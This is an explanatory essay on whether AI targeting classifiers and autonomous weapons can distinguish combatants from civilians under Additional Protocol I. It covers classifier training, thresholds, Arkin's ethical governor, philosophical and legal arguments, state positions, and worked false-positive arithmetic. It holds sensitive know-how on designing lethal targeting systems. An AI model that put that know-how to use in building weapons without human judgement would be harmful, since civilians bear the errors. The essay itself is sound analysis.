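# Can AI Systems Be Given the Values Needed to Tell Combatants from Civilians?

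## The question, the rule, and how a classifier learns

The law of war lets armed forces attack enemy fighters and forbids them to attack civilians. Lawyers call this the principle of distinction. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose targets, and some weapons select and strike a target without further human action, so it matters whether anyone can build the judgement this principle requires into such systems. Such judgement matters when, for example, a drone films a man without a uniform walking along a track with a rifle on his shoulder. He may belong to an armed group, or he may be a hunter or a guest on his way to a wedding where people will fire into the air. The film could look the same in each case, yet only the fighter is a lawful target.

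### What the law requires

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who cannot tell whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Anyone who wants to shoot the man on the track therefore needs grounds for thinking he is a fighter.

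Under the exception in Article 51(3), civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a farmer who joins a single ambush on Monday is a lawful target during the ambush and a protected civilian again on Tuesday. Article 41 protects fighters who are hors de combat, or out of the fight: those in the enemy's power, those who clearly express an intention to surrender, and those left defenceless by wounds or sickness, provided they attempt no hostile act and do not try to escape. If the man on the track is a fighter, he can gain this protection in about a second by dropping the rifle and raising his hands.

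Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I, according to Wikiwand's encyclopedia page *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Israel has not signed. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, customary law contains the same rules on the conduct of hostilities and binds every party to an armed conflict, including states that have not ratified the treaty.

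### When a civilian becomes a target

The Protocol contains no definition of taking a direct part in hostilities. Between 2003 and 2008 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, discussed the phrase with panels of 40 to 50 legal experts. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, then set out the organisation's own reading. An act has to pass three tests, all of them at once:

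1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage the military operations or capacity of a party to the conflict, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
2. Direct causation: the act brings about that harm in one causal step, or forms an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
3. Belligerent nexus: the specific design of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

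The hunter and the wedding guest do not cause enough harm to meet the threshold. A man who fires on soldiers as they loot his house directly harms them, but he is defending himself, not helping one side beat the other, so his act lacks the nexus and he stays a civilian. Melzer points out that otherwise soldiers could make their own unlawful attack lawful by provoking resistance to it. The nexus is also missing when an ordinary bank robber shoots at police, or when refugees clog a road and hold up an army, although it may well be present when civilians block the same road to cover a rebel retreat. Because the nexus depends on the objective purpose of the act and not on anyone's private motives, the attacker does not have to work out what a person is thinking, but he still needs to know a good deal about what is happening around that person.

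Direct causation is the least settled of the tests. A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part, while someone who buys or smuggles the components of a bomb does not, however indispensable the components are. Melzer's experts could not agree about rebels who assemble the bombs. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes a newer gap, using the example of a civilian volunteer who gives a team of autonomous hacking programs a goal, starts them and walks away. The programs generate every later decision, so his act does not cause the harm in one step, and there are no other people whose joint operation he could belong to. The existing wording therefore classes him with weapons scientists as an indirect participant, which fits poorly with the purpose of the rule. Anyone who lists targetable conduct for a machine will have to decide such questions.

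In a war between regular armies, these tests seldom come up. Domestic law fixes who belongs to the armed forces, and soldiers wear uniforms and insignia, so an observer can often tell their status from a distance. A soldier on active duty is generally a lawful target whatever he is doing, unless he is a medic, a chaplain or hors de combat. Irregular armed groups wear uniforms inconsistently if at all, and their membership is informal and often secret. Melzer therefore ties membership to what a person does for the group. Only people with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities, count as members. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians if they do nothing more. Melzer rules out abstract affiliation and family ties as criteria because they invite error and abuse.

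*Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), an article that compares this guidance with the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, describes two ways a civilian can lose immunity. Someone who takes on a continuous combat function can be targeted at any time until he really withdraws from the group, while someone who joins in now and then can be targeted only while he does so. The man with the rifle might fit either description or neither, and the picture doesn't show most of the evidence that would decide it, such as what he did last month and whose orders he follows.

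Melzer gives no figure for how sure an attacker must be. He asks for the certainty that an attacker can reasonably reach in the circumstances, rather than the strict standard of a criminal trial. Those circumstances include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. The guidance does not bind states, since only treaties and custom can do that.

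The British campaign group Article 36 argued in a 2019 policy note that a machine's detection of a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on the person's clothes, gestures, height or location. The group shares its name with the Protocol's article on new weapons. Its point about firearms follows from the three tests alone, though lawyers and philosophers dispute how much closer a machine could ever get to identifying valid targets.

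### How engineers build a classifier

The software that would sort the man on the track is a classifier, a program that assigns an input to a category. Engineers collect past cases with the answers attached, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its output matches those answers. Nobody writes a rule for recognising fighters. People still make choices at each stage, and these are easy to overlook once the system is running.

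Training a classifier begins with examples, such as clips of drone video or records of phone use. Someone decides where these examples come from, and the classifier will perform poorly on whatever the examples leave out. According to SIPRI, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities are often missing from the data. Combat footage may also contain very few surrenders, because they are rare and brief. A long war makes the examples outdated by changing how civilians move about and how many of them have disabilities.

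Each example then needs a label, which is the answer the classifier learns from. A person can label a picture of a dog by looking at it, but a clip of a man with a rifle does not show whether he is a fighter. That label has to come from another source, perhaps an intelligence file or the man's later capture, and it will often be an analyst's opinion. "Fighter" in the training data then means "someone our analysts took for a fighter". According to SIPRI, if the data characterise enemy behaviour as groups of young men carrying weapons, the system may classify men who are hunting, or celebrating with gunfire, as lawful targets.

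The program also needs features, the measurable properties of an input from which it computes its answer. Engineers may pick them by hand (the number of phones a person has used in a month, say), or they may feed in raw pixels and let the training procedure find useful patterns, but even then they choose the sensors. No sensor measures belligerent nexus or a continuous combat function, so the features have to be proxies, measurable things that stand in for them. SIPRI gives prepaid phone cards and movement in armed groups as examples of proxies for fighter status. But in some communities civilians commonly use prepaid phones, and people carry weapons together to hunt or to attend a ceremony. A machine-learning system can also pick up correlations that its designers never intended. A man's phone records, for instance, will include his relatives, so the system could learn to use family ties,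 which Melzer excluded as a criterion.

At a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm in February 2025, 15 experts discussed a hypothetical munition that circles over an area and holds its fire when it detects a person with their arms raised above their head. Several objected that this proxy would miss some people who had surrendered, because people surrender differently in different cultures. The example gives no error rate, but it shows how an engineer's idea of surrender can replace the definition in Article 41.

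The training objective is a formula for how wrong the program is on the examples. In a common version, the program gives each example a score *p* between 0 and 1 for "fighter". The penalty is −ln *p* if the label is "fighter" and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is "civilian". For a person labelled a fighter, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The training procedure changes the program's internal numbers in small steps to lower the average penalty, going through the whole collection many times. The objective measures agreement with the labels, so if the labels depart from Article 51, lowering the penalty can make the program reproduce those departures more closely.

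After training, the program can score people who were not in its training data. Suppose it gives the man on the track 0.83. If the engineers have tested the program on new examples and found that about 83 per cent of people with such scores were labelled "fighter", the score is the frequency of that label among people who resemble him in the measured features. It contains no other information about him. SIPRI holds that such outputs are statistical correlations and so cannot replace the human judgement of context that the law requires in identifying a target.

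Finally, somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the system treats a person as a possible target. The same man could be listed at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (protected people wrongly classed as targets) but increases false negatives (lawful targets that the system misses). The share of flagged people who are really fighters also depends on how common fighters are in the population. The Protocol offers a presumption in favour of the civilian, and Melzer offers a standard of reasonable certainty, but neither gives the number that the software needs.

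### What happens after the score

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action, so a score above the threshold can lead straight to an attack. Article 36 describes how sensors gather data, algorithms compare the data with a stored target profile, and the weapon applies force before any person has evaluated what the sensors recorded. The people who launched the weapon have decided to attack without specifying the exact time and place. A decision support system, by contrast, proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide. Its false positives kill nobody unless somebody acts on them, and people have at least a chance to ask whether there is a wedding in the village that day. How much that chance helps depends on how much time and information they have and how willing they are to reject the system's suggestion.

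The same classifier could be used in either kind of system, so the systems differ in where human judgement enters. With an autonomous weapon, people must make all their judgements beforehand, when they choose the labels, set the threshold, and decide when and where to switch the weapon on. This is why so much of the diplomatic argument concerns control. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC warned states to act now if people are to keep meaningful control over the use of force.

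### Three meanings of "giving a system values"

People may mean quite different things by giving such a system values. The most modest is choosing the labels it learns from. A team that labels bomb-makers as targets has taken a position on direct causation, and the classifier will apply that position to thousands of cases without anyone debating it again.

One can also give a system values by specifying how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a commander holds that killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go. If *p* is the probability that the man is a fighter, an attack makes sense on those terms only when *p* is greater than 9 × (1 − *p*), which means above 0.9. The ratio is invented, and no treaty contains one. But a team that doesn't choose a ratio still uses one, because the penalty formula above, unchanged and with a threshold of one half, treats the two errors as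 equally bad. In this sense, as with labels, every targeting classifier already has values, and the open question is whether they are good enough for the task.

The most ambitious meaning is to train a general model to make moral judgements. The usual candidate is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers or on written principles. An officer could describe the man, the track and the wedding season to such a model in ordinary words and ask whether an attack would be right. The reply isn't limited to a fixed list of categories, so it could take account of circumstances that nobody thought of when the model was built. But it is also much harder to say whose values the reply expresses, because they come from millions of writers as well as from the developers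 and the people who rated the model's answers.

A familiar objection to all of these is "garbage in, garbage out," programmers' shorthand for the claim that faulty input yields faulty output. Applied to targeting, it means that a system can tell fighters from civilians only as well as its data, its design choices and its makers' values allow.

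## Legal and philosophical arguments about putting the judgement into a machine

People who raise the "garbage in, garbage out" objection accept that engineers can put some version of human judgement into a machine, and doubt only how good it will be. Several roboticists and philosophers argue that nobody can put the judgement in at all, or that it would be wrong to let a machine use it even if somebody could. Their arguments often combine premises about the machines that existed when they wrote, which better machines can make false, with premises about what a machine is or what people owe each other in war, which do not depend on how good the machines are.

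### What robots lacked in 2012

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, called for a worldwide ban on robots that choose human targets. Noel Sharkey was then a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield. His argument about distinction runs:

1. A robot that chooses its own targets can respect the principle of distinction only if it has adequate sensing, a definition of "civilian" that a computer can apply, and common sense about what is happening on the battlefield.
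2. Robots have none of these.
3. So robots cannot respect the principle, and states should prohibit them.

Sharkey wrote that cameras, sonar, lasers and heat sensors could tell a robot that something was human, but not much else. He noted that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. He thought robots might acquire some limited powers of discrimination, in narrow conditions, within fifty years. That forecast was too pessimistic, because some of those powers arrived much sooner. According to Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and some existing weapons can recognise signs of surrender such as raised hands. Wood gives no error rates, and both tasks are much easier than telling a guerrilla from a farmer.

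Sharkey's best example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives onto the radar if the signal isn't friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school. This description is fair, but a camera and a good map would supply some of the information the Harpy lacks.

Common sense is harder to assess. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, meaning no practical amount of computing would be enough. He offered no proof and allowed in a footnote that some unforeseen development could change his mind. Large language models may be such a development, since they can answer questions about weddings, hunting seasons and checkpoints although nobody programmed those subjects into them. People have to measure whether they do so reliably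 enough to bear on a decision to kill, and a general doubt from 2012 no longer settles the question.

Faster hardware than was available in 2012 would not supply the missing definition of "civilian". Sharkey compared programming to writing a knitting pattern, since a computer can carry out any procedure that somebody can write down in enough detail. Nobody has written down such a procedure for identifying civilians. Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 Geneva Convention, on Sharkey's reading, leaves the matter to common sense. An engineer can respond by writing down as much of the law as possible or by having the machine learn from examples.

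### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out to write the laws of war into robots' software, with funding from the US Army. His 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* argues that robots might behave better than soldiers. In his view, a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when the target is uncertain. It feels neither fear nor anger, and it can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin also hoped that robots would avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. He predicted that robots would behave better than human soldiers, whose record he thought poor, but not that they would behave perfectly.

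His laboratory's contribution was the ethical governor, which takes its name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. It is a program that sits between the software that proposes an action and the controls that carry it out. A person must first have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The prototype of 2009, which ran in a simulator, then checked each proposed attack as follows:

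1. The robot's perception software assigns the target to a class, such as combatant, with a certainty λ. The governor treats the target as identified only if λ reaches a threshold τ, which people set before the mission.
2. The governor turns the sensor data and mission information into logical statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone, or that it is close to a medical facility.
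3. It fetches the constraints that apply. One memory holds the laws of war, which people can change only with a special two-key permission, and another holds the rules of engagement for the mission.
4. It checks every prohibition, and a single match blocks the attack. One prohibition in the prototype reads, in effect, "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark".
5. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one rule of engagement requires lethal force, the governor blocks the attack.
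6. It searches through weapons and firing positions for the combination that will stop the target with the least estimated collateral damage, and skips any position that would break a prohibition. If the damage is still too great for the target's military importance, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon is left, there is no attack.
7. It releases the attack or suppresses it. When a constraint has blocked the attack, it tells the operator which one.

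If F stands for a prohibition and O for an obligation, the attack gets as far as the search for a weapon only when

(λ ≥ τ) and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ).

Suppose that the perception software classes a man on a track as a combatant with a certainty of 0.95, and that the threshold is 0.9. There is no clinic or monument nearby, a rule of engagement requires force against armed men in that valley, and a small weapon is enough, so the governor permits the shot. If the man is a wedding guest, every step of the logic was correct but a civilian is dead, because the software misclassified him as a combatant.

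Sharkey made this criticism at the time, writing that the governor has no sensors of its own and no means of telling a baby from a wounded soldier. Arkin's group largely agreed. Their design assumed that accurate identification would become possible, and in 2010 Arkin listed the perception of "combatant-noncombatant status" among the "daunting problems remaining". The governor therefore does not solve the problem of identification, but it shows that some of the law can be written as rules quite easily. A ban on strikes within a set distance of a hospital, for example, needs a map and a way to measure distance. A machine may keep to such a ban more faithfully than a frightened gunner, but Article 51 does not set a distance for a machine to measure.

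Sharkey also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin proposed giving the robot "guilt", a single number that rises each time the system registers an ethical violation. When the number passes a maximum, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat. If a court forces the owner of a care home to install one because he has been letting the residents freeze, somebody has made an ethical decision about the heating, but the heating itself has not become ethical. Sharkey is right about the word, though the mechanism might be a sensible safety cut-off. People still choose what counts as a violation and how many to allow.

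Arkin also proposed a human operator who would watch the robot's reasoning and step in when it was about to go wrong. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, gave two reasons to doubt this safeguard. A robot that has to consult an operator loses the speed and independence that armies want from it. It also has to identify which cases to refer, and recognising that a case is morally difficult takes the same judgement as resolving it. The second reason seems a little too strong, because software can refer every case with a score near the threshold without understanding ethics. But it will not refer the wedding guest with a score of 0.95, because nothing in the score marks him as a hard case.

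### Can anybody write moral judgement down?

Arkin's critics thought that the trouble went deeper than perception. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection that would still hold if the sensors were perfect. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, sets out their first argument like this:

1. For autonomous weapons to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable, that is, reducible to an exhaustive list of principles.
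2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

The arguments that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules come mostly from two philosophers. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will strike us as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy holds that good judgement responds to the particular case and does not use general principles at all. Philosophers who believe in moral rules, including Mill and W. D. Ross, also thought that people need judgement to apply them. Steele and Heinze likewise argue in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons* that morality in war is too ambiguous for rules fixed in advance.

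The rule "do not fire at anyone whose arms are raised" needs an exception for signallers, because a man may raise his arms to signal to a mortar crew. That exception needs its own exception, because a surrendering man may also wave to his comrades to come out. The law is similarly hard to reduce to a complete set of rules. Melzer's three tests for direct participation are about as careful as such a code gets, but his experts still could not agree on whether people who assemble bombs are participating directly.

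Danaher is less sure than the three philosophers that judgement resists codification, and says he would not bet his life on it. His better point is that a programmer can use machine learning to have the machine infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so nobody has to state them. This was still partly a forecast when he wrote it in 2015, but learning from examples is now the usual way to build a classifier.

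The argument that machines can never make moral judgements because moral judgement is not codifiable fails as a proof, since it relies on two different meanings of "codifiable". McDowell and Dancy give grounds for thinking that no list of principles which a person could write out and apply mechanically will match good judgement. But a classifier does not need moral judgement to be codifiable in that sense, because nobody writes out its principles. One could instead define "codifiable" to cover any finite program, including a trained network, which consists of a great many numbers and instructions for multiplying and adding them. McDowell's evidence would then no longer be relevant, because he was discussing codes of conduct and showed nothing about the limits of a program with a billion numbers.

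Training a machine on labelled cases moves the difficulty into the labels. In one way this method suits Dancy's view of ethics rather well, because experienced people can judge each case without saying which principle they used, and the machine learns from their verdicts. But a labeller's good judgement cannot settle the law on the bomb-maker or supply the deciding fact missing from the clip of the man on the track.

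McDowell's awkward cases are also a problem for trained networks. Any set of labelled examples, however large, is compatible with many different rules that agree on those examples and disagree elsewhere. If no example shows armed men at a wedding, the labels do not determine how the classifier should treat them. A lawyer can read through a written code and notice that weddings are missing, but with a trained network somebody has to think of weddings and then test for them.

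So the codifiability objection, which began as a claim about what machines can never do, turns into the "garbage in, garbage out" objection. This is a testable claim about how often a particular system goes wrong on cases unlike the ones it learned from.

Sparrow would say that this misses the point, because he sees ethics as "a realm of meanings". To know whether a killing is murder, one has to apply ideas such as intention, legitimacy and justice, and no set of rules for sorting killings explains why murder is a great evil. He may well be right that a classifier understands none of this. But a vending machine can sort coins without understanding what money is, because coins differ in weight and size. The more pressing problem is that the man on the track may not differ from a fighter in anything the drone can measure.

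### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser recognise that a machine without moral judgement might still pick the right targets. According to Danaher, they distinguish three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake is a failure to detect a relevant fact, such as a white flag. A moral mistake is a wrong judgement about what the facts require, and a practical mistake is a sound decision badly carried out, for example too late. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Danaher gives a hypothetical example in which a soldier of sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time, which makes it hard to insist on using the soldier.

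Their answer is an argument that does not depend on error rates:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to act for the right moral reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it has no attitudes such as taking a fact to count in favour of an action.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even if it always picks the right target.

They support the demand for right reasons with the example of a sociopath who joins the army. He kills only lawful targets, but no moral consideration moves him, and most of us would be uneasy about sending him. Deploying autonomous weapons would mean adopting a policy of sending many like him.

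Engineering progress since 2012 does not affect this argument, unless one thinks that current models really do take facts as reasons, which philosophers dispute. The argument has other weaknesses. The lack of right reasons is presented as a serious consideration rather than grounds for an absolute prohibition, and a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it, so error rates still matter. The unease about the sociopath may also come from a suspicion that he will eventually kill somebody he shouldn't, which we are supposed to ignore in the example.

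Other philosophers reject the argument outright. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, contends that it is unsound. In the same year Madock, a philosopher at the University of Florida, asked readers to imagine a war fought by autonomous weapons in which nobody dies. He argues that fighting such a war must be permissible, so a theory that forbids the weapons merely because they lack reasons, respect or responsibility cannot be correct. His argument works against an absolute ban but is weaker against the three philosophers' actual position, because a bloodless war is a case where other considerations would outweigh theirs.

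Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument matters less to the principle of distinction than it may seem to. Article 51 protects civilians from attack and contains nothing about the attacker's motives. A soldier who hates the enemy but shoots only at lawful targets has not broken it. Their argument may be a reason not to use autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show whether a weapon can tell a fighter from a civilian.

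### Respect for the person in the sights

Sparrow is also looking for an objection that accuracy would not remove, and he finds it in an essay by Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever we do to a person intentionally must be something we aim at him as a subject, a being with a point of view. Sparrow's argument can be put this way:

1. The rules about whom one may kill in war rest on respect, which requires a relationship between the person who kills and the person who dies.
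2. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, no person decides whether that individual should live or die, so the relationship is missing.
3. So killing by autonomous weapon fails to respect the enemy's humanity, however accurate the weapon is.

Sparrow then raises the main difficulty himself, which is that the argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship holds between the officer who launches it and the people it kills, much as with a cruise missile. An officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows who is there, and most people do not think this makes the missile forbidden. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom co-wrote the 2015 paper, later acknowledged the same difficulty in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, writing that critics have struggled to explain why death by machine should make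 a significant moral difference.

Sparrow therefore falls back on convention, arguing that what counts as respect depends partly on what a society understands by it. Mutilating a corpse, for example, is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes no suffering. Sparrow cites a survey in which the public was hostile to robots being allowed to kill, and he takes this to mean that people think it treats human beings like vermin. He admits that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics would like, but considers it strong enough to justify a treaty. The argument is vulnerable because people may get used to the weapons. It also applies to enemy soldiers as much as to civilians, so it is an argument against killing anyone by machine and has little to do with telling the two apart.

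Arkin asks that robots do better than soldiers, and Howard, in *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, agrees that the standard should be the average soldier rather than moral perfection. Sparrow replies that when an innocent life is at stake, the standard arguably is perfection. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. This argument is persuasive about negligence but less so about honest mistakes, which careful soldiers also make. Melzer asks for the certainty an attacker can reasonably reach, and Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible. A person or machine that met those standards would still sometimes kill the wrong person.

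### Wood's argument that the duty falls on people

Wood, who leads a research group on military technology and ethics in Hamburg, thinks that critics have misread the law. He argues:

1. The principle of distinction governs attacks, and only people carry out attacks. A rifle or a bomb distinguishes nothing, and the law does not require it to.
2. People can direct many autonomous weapons at specific military objectives if they know what the weapon does reliably and limit where and when they use it.
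3. So the principle forbids some uses of autonomous weapons and gives no ground for prohibiting the whole class.

Wood's hardest case is an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians usually work. He assumes the target is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everybody in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, recognising them by their combat dress, and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes misclassifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, and that using the bomb when the drone is available would be unlawful, because Article 57 requires attackers to minimise civilian harm.

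Many readers will feel that there is a difference between a cleaner who dies because she was near the target and one whom the drone singles out and shoots. Wood answers that there can be no breach unless somebody committed it. The commander aimed at a command centre with either weapon, and the drone can't commit a breach because it is not an agent. Steele and Heinze start from a similar thought but conclude that there may be nobody to hold responsible if officers and designers can no longer predict what a weapon will do and the weapon itself cannot be guilty. Wood would say that an officer shouldn't launch a weapon he cannot predict well enough for the mission.

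The example depends largely on the building, which gives the commander a military objective before the drone has classified anybody. If he sends the same drone to hunt fighters through a market district, he has no such objective until the software picks out a person, and the attack is then directed at a military objective only if the software is right. Article 51 also prohibits means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, a 2024 article, warns that it is hard to see how anyone could adequately direct a seriously unreliable weapon. So Wood is right that the duty falls on people, but in the market they can fulfil it only with a good enough classifier.

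Sparrow accepts part of Wood's case. In a reply to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as "Evil Means"* (2016), he observes that even anti-personnel mines can be used lawfully behind a marked fence that keeps civilians out.

Wood makes two further legal points. The first is that Article 41 puts the burden of signalling surrender on the person surrendering, because it protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". This is a reply to critics who say that a robot would have to read a soldier's intentions. A soldier can lay down his weapon and raise his hands, or show a white flag. Pilots can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. A machine needs no theory of mind to detect these visible signals, although it does need examples of the gestures people really use.

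The wounded are harder, because an unconscious man expresses nothing. Sparrow points out that he may look to a computer just like a soldier lying in ambush. Here Wood relies on the Rendulic Rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which commanders' decisions are judged by the information reasonably available to them at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and must spare him if he can no longer defend himself. The crew of a helicopter overhead may not be able to tell that he is defenceless, and they are not legally to blame for that.

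Wood accepts that a weapon's limits restrict where people may use it, so his argument does not let an army excuse any mistake by choosing a weapon with poor sensors. A commander who leaves a better sensor behind has also failed in his duty under Article 57 to verify the target. But the Rendulic Rule concerns blame, and it can clear the commander without making the weapon any better at recognising a wounded man.

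### Does recognising a tank require values?

Much of the disagreement disappears once one specifies what the weapon is meant to target. Sparrow, who wants a ban, agrees that machines can reliably tell military from civilian objects in submarine warfare (few submarines carry civilians), air combat and attacks on air defences. He says autonomous weapons are not "inherently indiscriminate". Wood adds that most autonomous weapons in use or under development are designed to hit equipment.

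Recognising a tank by its outline, heat or sound is object classification and requires no moral judgement. But the classifier's makers still have to decide how often it may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and a commander has to decide whether to release the weapon near a building site. A weapon can also identify a tank correctly and still have the wrong target, since, as Sparrow mentions, some old tanks now stand in playgrounds for children to climb on.

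| Target | What sensors can establish | What somebody must still find out or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Speed and heading | Where and when to switch the system on |
| Tank | Shape, heat, sound | Whether anyone is using it, who is nearby, how much harm to accept |
| Soldier in uniform | Clothing, weapon, raised hands | Whether he is a medic, or too badly wounded to fight |
| Armed person without uniform | Weapon and where it points | Whom the act is meant to help, and whether it is self-defence |
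| Lookout with a phone | A person holding a phone | Nearly everything |

Wood proposes that machines, too, should presume that anyone without a uniform is a civilian, and hold fire until that person commits a hostile act. The machine then only has to establish whether the person is armed and whether he is pointing the weapon at friendly troops or protected people, which are both object recognition tasks. Under this scheme, the machine would not fire on the man on the track, whoever he is, or on the lookout, and it might not fire on someone laying a bomb. Wood accepts that a conservative program will produce these false negatives.

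He also thinks that such a program is unlikely to hit anyone the law protects. Melzer's civilian who fires on soldiers as they loot his house is a counterexample. The civilian is armed and aiming at friendly troops, so the program would shoot him. To tell him from a fighter, the machine would have to recognise the looting as a crime by its own side. This case may be rare, but it shows that object recognition can replace judgement only where the law attaches protection to something visible. Belligerent nexus is not visible in that way, and a system that has to assess it needs either a much richer account of the situation or a person who has one.

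### Where the Red Cross, campaigners and states stand

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), produced with a clinic at Harvard Law School, concluded that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet legal standards and that governments should ban them. By 2016, in a passage that Wood quotes, the organisation was writing of "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in distinguishing targets. The newer wording is easier to defend but gives weaker support for a ban. If the difficulties might be surmountable, a permanent ban needs another justification, such as Sparrow's argument from respect.

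In 2021 the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and all those that target people. It wanted strict limits on the rest, which would target only objects, including limits on the kind of target, where and for how long the weapons are used, and whether civilians are present. These proposals would allow the systems that both Sparrow and Wood think can distinguish well, but they would prohibit the drone in the command centre, which Wood believes a commander could have a duty to use. In November 2026 the ICRC was still pressing states to act.

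The United States has no such prohibition. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, allows autonomous weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. More than 120 states have said they want binding international rules, while the United States, Russia, India and Israel have resisted a new treaty.

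States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. Their group of experts was still debating the definition of an autonomous weapon in 2025, and its mandate ran to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a text. In 2012 Sharkey recommended that campaigners and willing governments pursue a separate treaty instead, as they had for landmines, where 133 states signed, and cluster munitions, where 107 adopted the text. The United States, Russia and China signed neither treaty, but Sharkey noted that there had been little substantial use of either weapon since.

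## What the arithmetic of classification shows

A targeting classifier's error rate depends partly on its data and its makers' values, but also on how rare fighters are and how closely they resemble everyone else. Errors from the last two causes would remain even if every label were correct.

### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong targets

In an example with invented numbers, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 3 per cent are fighters and therefore lawful targets. A classifier flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians.

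| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Civilians | 19,400 | 950,600 | 970,000 |
| All adults | 46,400 | 953,600 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27,000 of the 46,400 flags are correct, a precision of 58 per cent. The classifier flags 90 per cent of fighters and only 2 per cent of civilians, but civilians outnumber fighters by 32 to one, so that 2 per cent amounts to 19,400 people. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because the classifier is right about 97.8 per cent of the adults and a program that flagged nobody would be right about 97 per cent.

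The phrase "error rate" is also ambiguous. Statisticians usually define the false positive rate as the share of civilians whom the classifier flags, which here is 2 per cent. The law article *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses almost the same phrase for the share of flags that are wrong, which here is 42 per cent. A single figure, such as the 10 per cent error that journalists have reported for the Israeli system Lavender, is therefore unclear unless readers know what it is a percentage of.

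To reach a precision of 90 per cent while still catching 27,000 fighters, the classifier could wrongly flag only 3,000 civilians. That is 0.31 per cent of the civilians, less than a sixth of the original rate. Wolf gives the example of a set of proxies so strict that 99 per cent of the people who match all of them are targets, but only half of the targets match. In the imaginary territory, that would mean flagging 15,000 fighters and about 150 civilians, and missing the other 15,000 fighters. Because a stricter standard reduces wrong flags but misses more fighters, an army needs better information to reduce both kinds of error.

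Human reviewers could supply some of that information. To raise precision from 58 to 90 per cent, they would have to reject about 85 per cent of the wrong flags without rejecting a single fighter. Wolf points out that reviewers can judge from the program's own data whether the result seems right, or they can check a fact the program did not use. Either way, they take time and reject some real targets.

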